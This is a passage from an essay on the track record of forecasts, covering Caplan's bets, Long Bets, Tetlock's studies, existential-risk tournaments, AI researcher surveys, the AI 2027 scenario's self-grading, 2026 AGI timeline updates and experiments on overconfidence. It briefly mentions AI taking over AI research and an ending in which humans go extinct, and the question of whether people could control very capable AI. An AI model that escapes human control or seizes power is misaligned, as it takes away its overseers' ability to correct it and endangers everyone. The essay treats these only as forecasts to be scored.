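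The origin of Covid remains an open question. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (Weissman, 2026) finds that the odds strongly favour a research-related origin. Superforecasters, who have proven accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments, still lean towards a natural origin.

The blogger Scott Alexander won $250,000 in 2026 by betting that new evidence over two years would not shift superforecasters to the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. He admits in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* that he was betting at least as much on how rarely people change their minds as on the virus's origin. Regardless of who paid, Rees's prediction therefore cannot yet be counted as right or wrong.

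### Caplan's winning streak

Caplan had won all 23 of his resolved bets when the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science published *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*. He concedes that one win can be luck but argues that an unbroken record on many subjects is due almost entirely to skill.

If each bet had been a coin toss, the chance of 23 straight wins would have been about one in 8.4 million. With a 97% chance of winning each bet, it would have been about one in two. Caplan's bets were therefore almost certainly not coin tosses, but someone who bet only on near certainties could easily have matched his record. Luu attributed the perfect score to cautious predictions, and Caplan gives a similar explanation in *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, on Bet On It. He credits "numeracy and normalcy", and looks for opponents who exaggerate or think this time is different.

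Caplan still needs some skill to find people who will accept terms that are bad for them. Some of the bets were also risky. According to a post on Econlib, an economics website, he might have lost a 2008 bet on falling petrol prices without the boom in American shale oil. He also bet that no large member state would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by only a month, since Britain left on 31 January 2020. A reader of Bet On It defends the win on the grounds that the real argument was about whether the Union was close to collapse.

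A list of accepted bets leaves out people who refused to bet. Caplan, for example, tried and failed to get the commentator John Podhoretz to bet on a claim about Iran's nuclear programme. Such refusals may show that people do not believe their own rhetoric.

Caplan's method worked less well for artificial intelligence. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, he bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A that March, and Caplan said he would probably lose. His bets are evidence that dramatic predictions usually fail, but he chose most of his opponents because they exaggerated, so his record cannot show how often more careful predictions of change come true.

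### The Long Bets register

*How Warren Buffett won his multi-million dollar long bet*, the Long Now Foundation's history of its betting register, Long Bets, begins with a 1995 bet between Kirkpatrick Sale, a critic of technology, and Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine. Sale predicted that by 2020 the world would suffer a currency collapse, warfare between rich and poor, and environmental disasters across whole continents. Kelly bet $1,000 against this prediction. The editor they had chosen as judge ruled narrowly for Kelly, and Sale disputed the verdict.

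The foundation launched the register in 2002, but according to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, it never really caught on. The foundation publishes individual results and has reviewed a dozen bets and predictions about 2020, but it does not seem to have published an overall score for optimists and pessimists. The entries would be an odd sample for such a score. They include predictions about women in professional sport and the survival of the euro, and one that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth by 2018.

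The rules also discourage moderate forecasts. jefftk (2019) explains in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* that both sides put up the same amount, at least $200, and the winner's charity receives the stakes plus half of the investment income. A donor who invested the money independently could give all the income to charity. If investments return 7% a year and the donor places no value on the opponent's charity, a ten-year bet is worthwhile only for someone at least 66% sure of winning, and a thirty-year bet only for someone at least 88% sure. A forecaster who thinks a technology has a 60% chance of arriving within thirty years therefore has no financial reason to register a bet on it.

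### Bets still to be decided

Several open bets concern how fast AI will improve or what it will do to the world:

| Prediction | For | Against | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do at least eight of ten difficult tasks | Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus | End of 2027 |
| A computer passes a long Turing test | Ray Kurzweil | Mitchell Kapor | 2029 |
| American productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year | Erik Brynjolfsson | Robert Gordon | End of 2029 |
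| AI has ended the world | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Bryan Caplan | 1 January 2030 |

Kapor, a software entrepreneur, made his bet with Kurzweil in 2002. Three judges must each interview the computer and three humans for two hours apiece, so the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 passed for human do not settle the bet. The longer interviews give judges much more time to notice mistakes, which makes them a better test of Kurzweil's forecast than most short ones.

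The productivity bet covers output per hour from 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon, an economist, thinks recent inventions have done less for growth than electricity and the car engine did. Output per hour rises by about 20% over ten years if it grows at 1.8% a year, and by 16% if it grows at 1.5%, roughly the American rate between 2007 and 2019. A recession or the after-effects of the pandemic could easily produce a difference that small, so Brynjolfsson could win or lose for reasons unrelated to AI.

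In 2017, Caplan bet Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, that the world would still exist in 2030. Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings if he were right, so Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. If Caplan could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129 by 2030. On that assumption, the bet is good for Caplan if he puts the chance of survival above 65%, and good for someone in Yudkowsky's position who puts the chance of doom above 35%. Only Caplan can be declared the winner, because nobody would be left to declare Yudkowsky right.

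## Forecasts stated as probabilities

A bet shows only whether a person's confidence is above or below some threshold. A researcher who asks many people for the probabilities of many events can measure calibration directly. Philip Tetlock did this for almost twenty years. His forecasters mostly predicted political and economic events, but he also recorded whether they were optimists or pessimists about human progress.

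### Tetlock's boomsters and doomsters

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. More than half had doctorates. By 2003 they had given him 82,361 probability estimates.

A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's economic growth rising, falling or staying roughly the same. The expert gave each answer a probability, and the three added up to 100%. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on what he called discrimination, which corresponds to the resolution part of the Brier score. He compared them with a dart-throwing chimpanzee, which is equivalent to giving every answer a 33% chance, and with simple rules that extended recent trends.

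The experts were overconfident. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain or nearly certain did not. Compared with the "chimpanzee" strategy of giving every outcome the same probability, they were better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but their probabilities matched actual frequencies less closely. They did not clearly beat the trend rules in any field. Specialists predicted hardly any better on their own subject than experts on other subjects did.

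Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock left out questions the experts would have found too easy, so doing worse than random guessing doesn't show that they know nothing. The objection is fair, but it matters much less for comparisons between groups of experts.

Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts on several scales. One scale separated "boomsters", who trusted human ingenuity to keep raising living standards, from "doomsters", who expected growth to run into natural limits, much like Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich's disagreement about metals. Neither group was more accurate, and whether an expert was on the political left or right also made little difference.

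How people reasoned did matter. Tetlock borrowed an old saying, made famous by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. His hedgehogs confidently applied one idea to everything, while his foxes drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. The foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own speciality, perhaps because knowing more gave them more arguments for what they already believed.

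Tetlock tested several defenses of the hedgehogs' forecasts. He recalculated the scores to give credit for outcomes that had almost happened and to allow for people who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real danger. These adjustments narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not close it, and even the foxes scored worse than formal statistical models.

The tie between boomsters and doomsters is only indirect evidence about technology. A person's views on natural limits have little bearing on whether a ruling party will win its next election, so a real difference between the camps could easily go undetected across thousands of such questions. But the result counts against the idea that a hopeful or gloomy outlook makes someone a better forecaster in general.

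### A tournament about catastrophe

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament in which Tetlock's team took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that tracking accuracy systematically let researchers identify people who did substantially better than simple benchmarks. Tetlock called the best of them superforecasters.

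In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

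| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' figures give a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' figures give 0.58. Forecasting 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

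If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But improvements in language models contributed to all of them. If the four were bound to happen together or not at all, each group was badly surprised once rather than four times, and the chance of all four could be as high as the group's lowest figure for any one result, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

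AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH and similar tests in an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

Forecasters instead overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

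The experts in each field therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which put their forecasts closer to the outcome on AI and further from it on climate technology. People who choose to work on a technology may expect more from it, as Armstrong's figures for researchers working on general AI also suggest. If so, the experts' greater accuracy on the AI questions is weaker evidence of special insight than it seems.

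The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

Individual participants did not beat either a no-change forecast or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend rule.

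The no-change forecast did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. When no disaster happens, someone who always said 0% scores better than a forecaster who gave small but accurate probabilities. The same rule would have done very badly at forecasting the Mathematical Olympiad.

### Short-run accuracy and the risk of extinction

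The organisers wanted to know whether good short-range forecasters hold particular views about humanity's survival. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

For one study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

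The lack of a correlation is weak evidence for either side. It is also weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant to the question, because 38 questions measure skill poorly, especially when several depend on the same trend. If only a tenth of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.45 between skill and beliefs about extinction would show up as about 0.14 (0.45 times the square root of 0.1), just short of statistical significance in a group of 169.

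Opposite errors may also have cancelled out. Someone who expects all technology to advance quickly would have gained on the AI questions and lost on hydrogen and carbon capture. Using only the AI questions would avoid this problem, but would leave even fewer questions for measuring anyone's skill.

Forecasting a test score three years ahead requires little of the knowledge needed to forecast extinction, which depends on what very capable AI systems would do, whether people could control them, and how governments would respond. A person could be right about how fast AI would improve and wrong about the danger, or the reverse.

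The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts in this tournament, so their earlier successes don't give sceptics a strong reason to accept 0.12%. Their errors about AI also give the other side little support. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability about 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Even if that whole ratio counted as evidence of catastrophe, it would raise an estimate of 0.12% only to about 0.45%.

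More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers offer a longer record. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. The team knew of Tetlock's finding that experts lose to crude extrapolation, but hoped these forecasts would be more useful because trends in AI are fairly regular and the survey averaged many answers.

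Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the milestones in early 2023 and judged that AI had publicly reached ten. The survey had asked when each would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried. He therefore used the probabilities the researchers had given for five and a half years after the survey, and allowed a year for the work. Sorted by those probabilities, his verdicts are:

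| Researchers' probability | Milestones | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts were respectably calibrated for a small sample. Levermore estimates that the researchers expected about nine milestones, one fewer than he counted. He gives them a Brier score of 0.21 and finds that they would have done worse if they had made every date 1.5 times as distant, or closer by the same factor.

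The score is less impressive because someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that AI reached, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that figure beforehand, and Levermore's rounding of the probabilities probably made the researchers' score slightly worse. Still, they were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones.

Their largest errors became visible only later. The dates below are those by which the researchers gave a 50% chance:

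| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not reached by early 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Reached by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not reached by early 2023 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2024 | Reached by early 2023 |
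| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a student mathematics contest | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Arguably reached in 2026 |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant had scored 90. The researchers' typical answer had been that AI wouldn't have even a 10% chance of matching the best entrants until 2031, fifteen years after they were asked. The forecast of 2059 for proving new theorems looks decades too late after the AI results of 2026 on unit distances, matrix multiplication and the Riemann hypothesis, though people can argue about whether AI now proves theorems "routinely" and without help.

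Levermore had already noticed that AI was advancing faster than expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers seem to have judged tasks partly by how hard people find them. People find it much harder to win a mathematics contest than to fold a shirt, but that was a poor guide to which machines would learn first.

Researchers in a later survey made the same error about mathematics. In 2023, they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, according to Grace and colleagues. Three years later, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The survey's wording rules out human input, so under a strict reading, whether the proof counts depends on how much help the AI had.

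Nobody can yet check the researchers' dates for machines that outdo humans at every task. They gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT had appeared. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, yet Grace and colleagues report that researchers in 2023 put the automation of all jobs at 2116, about 70 years later. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outdo humans in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74 years. Seniority and citations made no clear difference.

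The word "feasible" also makes these surveys hard to grade, because outsiders cannot tell what a lab could do if it tried. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) instead asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which a grader can check.

### How the writers of "AI 2027" graded themselves

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes in detail how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass human abilities. In one of the scenario's two endings, humans go extinct. The year 2027 was the writers' single most likely date, although their medians were somewhat later.

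Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They measured the pace of progress relative to the scenario. For example, if something took twelve months and the scenario had it taking eight, the pace was 67%. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then raised this to about 75% in July 2026, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

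The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario valued the leading company at $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October.

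The overall figure depends on how one weights the predictions. A simple average of the fifteen numerical predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. That choice lowered their own grade, whereas Kurzweil's choices did not lower his. Another result depends on correcting an error in the graph they had published. The length of the programming tasks AI could complete was growing at only 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their forecasting model.

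They judged most of the scenario's descriptive statements to be on pace. Some of these were easy to get right. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, acknowledges that its account of how companies train models was already true when the scenario was published. The scenario's prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals was clearly wrong. The group puts the actual lead at two months or less.

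These results don't measure calibration, because the scenario describes a single path and gives no probabilities for its steps. A pace of 65% or 75% means that AI improved more slowly in 2025 than the scenario predicted. A reader who dismissed the scenario as fantasy would have made a larger error in the other direction.

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyzes a separate survey that asked people at the start of 2025 to forecast that year. The median forecasts for test scores were mostly close. Respondents slightly overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. So forecasters in 2025 did not simply repeat the errors of 2022.

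### How the dates changed in 2026

Forecasters have tended to move their dates for AGI in the same direction at the same time. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a collection of individual forecasts, people moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and mostly later in 2025. Everyone in the collection who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

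In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

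These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median respondent in both groups thought 80% likely. Combining the two answers puts the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%, so the date by which they thought AGI as likely as not is some years later. Respondents were also forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it arrives. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, had already complained that it presented forecasts of what panellists would say as probabilities of the events themselves, and the institute corrected its wording.

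The panel also raised its forecast of AI's importance over nine months. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, where credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8, the average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. In 2022 superforecasters were more cautious about AI than experts, but by 2026 they expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did.

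Even these forecasts soon looked slow. The institute asked experts to predict the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR, the research group that maintains the measurements, reported a model at 3.1 hours. Within three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by December.

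The AI Futures Project changed its dates more often. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50%. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

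Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, they calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92. However, the estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold.

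Forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict which way they will next change their minds, because they would already have made any change they could predict. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row in 2026. This is only weak evidence that it reacted slowly, since three random moves would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and the group had moved its dates later in 2025. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks many people should have changed their dates months before the METR report, and that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

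The expert panel's answers in the spring imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of reaching a milestone that is mostly more demanding before 2028. Part of this gap may be because the panel answered six months before the METR report.

The outcome at the end of 2027 will be better evidence against some of these forecasts than others. Someone who gave 35% thought such AI would probably not exist by then. The AI Futures Project also made its 2027 forecast for AI researchers conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, but called for such a slowdown in the same post. If governments or companies take that advice, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

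## Experiments on why people make and believe overconfident forecasts

In 2026 AI advanced faster than either the cautious expert panel or the much bolder AI Futures Project had expected. When people with such different outlooks make the same mistake, the cause may have little to do with optimism or pessimism. Psychologists and economists have looked for other causes by recording what people expect, how sure they are, and what then happens.

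### Ranges that are too narrow

When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, as few as half may contain it, according to *Overconfidence in probability distributions* by Soll, Palley and colleagues.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) studied 14,800 forecasts of the American stock market's return over the coming year. Chief financial officers gave an expected return, a low figure with a one in ten chance that the market would do worse, and a high figure with a one in ten chance that it would do better. The actual return should have fallen between the low and high figures 80% of the time, but did so only 31.5% of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration*, an earlier study of the same survey by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, found 36%.

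The executives' central guesses were good, since the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%. But their ranges were only 14.3 percentage points wide on average, while a range covering 80% of yearly returns since 1950 would be 40.6 points wide. The narrow ranges are enough to explain the low hit rate. If returns follow a bell curve with the spread they had during the survey, a correctly centred range of 14.3 points should contain the result about 32% of the time.

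Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so the sample contains fewer independent tests than answers. None of the 280 executives who answered in early 2008 gave a range that included the coming crash. But bad luck in a few quarters can't explain the whole result, because only 3.5% of all the ranges were as wide as the historical range.

Executives learned little from their mistakes. After a miss, they widened their next forecast range by about two points on average, and by the ninth miss they had stopped widening it. Those who were worst calibrated at the start adjusted least.

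Professional economists are also overconfident. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts in which the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right two-thirds of the time.

Economists' overconfidence depends on how far ahead they forecast. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares economists' stated uncertainty with their errors from 1982 to 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, typical errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the stated uncertainty implied (two to four times when squared). At shorter horizons, the economists were slightly more accurate than they thought. The long-range estimates are imprecise, especially for inflation. If overconfidence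 keeps growing with the horizon, it should be severe in forecasts made decades ahead, such as the Atomic Energy Commission's narrow range for nuclear capacity.

### The planning fallacy

People often expect their next project to finish on time even when they know their past ones ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. The students who finished had expected to take 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Four others had not finished two semesters later, so these averages understate the error. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by even that date.

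Another group of students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They expected schoolwork to take 5.8 days and other tasks 5.0, but the schoolwork took 10.7 days and the other tasks 9.2. They were about 70–74% sure of finishing by the time they predicted, but did so in roughly 40% of cases. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest. This makes it less likely that the students were simply trying to impress the researchers.

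When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a project, 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go according to plan. Only 3% were about possible problems and 7% about past projects. In another experiment, on a computer assignment, students who only recalled past assignments still tended to predict they would finish earlier than they did. This bias disappeared when students also had to describe how the assignment might finish as late as their earlier ones had. Their predictions were still off by about two days on average, but were now too late as often as too early.

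Students who predicted when someone else would finish made the opposite mistake, overestimating how long the work would take. The planning fallacy therefore better explains the promises of companies such as Ford, which was predicting its own driverless car, than those of a futurist predicting other people's inventions. It also does little to explain why Ehrlich expected famine too soon. People can also overestimate how long their own small tasks will take, as the technology site Silicon Canals notes.

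A common remedy is to set the plan aside and look at how long similar projects took. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* recommends this method to project managers. Someone planning a nuclear reactor can look up dozens of earlier reactors, but there is no such list for the first machine with human-level intelligence, so the forecast will depend on which past inventions seem similar.

### How added detail makes a forecast more convincing

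In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. But both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case of suspension.

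People make this error even when they see both statements. In another experiment, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In the Poland experiment, different people answered the two questions, so arguably nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning Poland may have alerted the second group to a danger that the first had failed to imagine, which would not be an error of logic.

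The wording of the question strongly affected students' answers. When they estimated the percentage of men in each group, 65% of them gave the more specific group the higher figure, but only 25% did when asked how many out of 100 men belonged to each group.

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the effect with 1,032 people and found it for only one of two imaginary characters. Linda was a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. People guessed that about 10 in 100 people like her were bank tellers, but that 19 in 100 were bank tellers and feminists. James was a rebellious man from an artistic family. People guessed that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and 15 in 100 were Republicans and artists, so the extra detail did not raise the estimate.

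It can matter a lot in a long scenario. Suppose a story about the future has five steps, each with an 80% chance. Every step is likely, so the whole story may seem likely too. If the steps are independent, its chance is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

For the whole story to have an 80% chance, each step would need a chance of about 96%. In practice, one step often makes the next more likely, which raises the story's overall probability, but a story can never be more probable than its least probable step.

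The blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* suggests asking how many details one's favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Added details are a good reason to doubt a story of boom or doom, but a much weaker reason to doubt its ending, which might come about in other ways. If a disaster can happen by five independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is about 41%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that thinking in scenarios makes people overestimate the chance that a plan will work when every step must succeed, and underestimate the chance of a failure that can happen in many unlikely ways. An engineer who makes this mistake could underestimate both how long a reactor will take to open and how likely it is to have an accident.

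### Why audiences believe confident people

Audiences often reward confidence. In 2004 the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone had people compare two imaginary financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the well-calibrated one.

The preference for confident sources weakens when the audience can see their mistakes. In experiments with mock jurors, published in 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it than if the witness had been unsure. But jurors learn of the error during the trial, while the audience for a twenty-year technology forecast may have forgotten who made it by the time it fails.

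Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported in 2018 that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who expressed uncertainty as a probability or a range. A futurist who gives a prediction a 70% chance might therefore lose less credibility than the earlier experiments suggest.

Gloomy or dismissive people may have a different advantage, which is that they seem more intelligent. In a 1983 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, students who read positive and negative book reviews rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and more expert, but less likeable. Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht later found that people expect cynics to be cleverer than others, although cynics generally do worse on tests of ability. Neither study was about technology, and a harsh review is closer to a sceptical prediction than to a prediction of doom.

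Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, whether it is good or bad. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group became more inclined to expect the result it had imagined. But Steven Sherman and colleagues found in a 1985 experiment that trying to imagine hard-to-picture symptoms of an invented disease made people think they were less likely to catch it. A vivid film about killer robots could therefore raise people's estimates of the danger, while an abstract argument about it could lower them.

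Credentials can also mislead an audience. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which social and behavioural scientists predicted social and psychological trends early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A year later, their forecasts were no better than those of ordinary people, and often worse, even though people saw experts as the most desirable guides to policy on such matters.

### What training and teamwork changed

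The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament, tested whether forecasters can become better calibrated. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about fifteen, with or without a training course of about an hour. The course taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible, and avoid both overconfidence and excessive caution.

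Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 2,860 forecasters' answers to 344 questions over three years. They put overconfidence at about 3% overall and 1% with both training and teamwork:

| Forecasters | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
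| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In teams, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mainly by making people less confident, while teamwork helped mainly by making them right more often. The benefit of training lasted all year. People were still too confident when they felt completely certain. Those forecasts came true only 84% of the time, less often than forecasts made with 95% confidence, which came true 90% of the time.

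Even the untrained people working alone were better calibrated than participants in most earlier studies, whose overconfidence averaged 9 points. Tetlock's earlier experts had averaged 12, and over 20 on long-range questions in their own field. Something the experiment did not vary must therefore have helped. All the volunteers had to give every possible outcome a probability, knew they would receive scores, and got regular feedback.

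Since everyone received feedback, the experiment cannot show how much the feedback helped. Forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than newcomers, which suggests they did not gradually learn calibration from their scores. The finance chiefs also learned little from seeing the market's return every year, though nobody sent them a score.

Teamwork made forecasters much more accurate. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) give Brier scores for the last week before questions closed, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. In the second year, untrained forecasters scored 0.26 alone and 0.16 in teams. Superforecasters, working in teams together, scored 0.07. The project had picked them for being in the top 2% the year before, so their score reflects skill as well as teamwork.

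The questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and IARPA had tried to exclude events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. The results therefore provide little evidence about forecasts of rare disasters or of technology in 2060. People who make thirty-year predictions also have to wait decades for feedback.

### What forecasters gain from confidence

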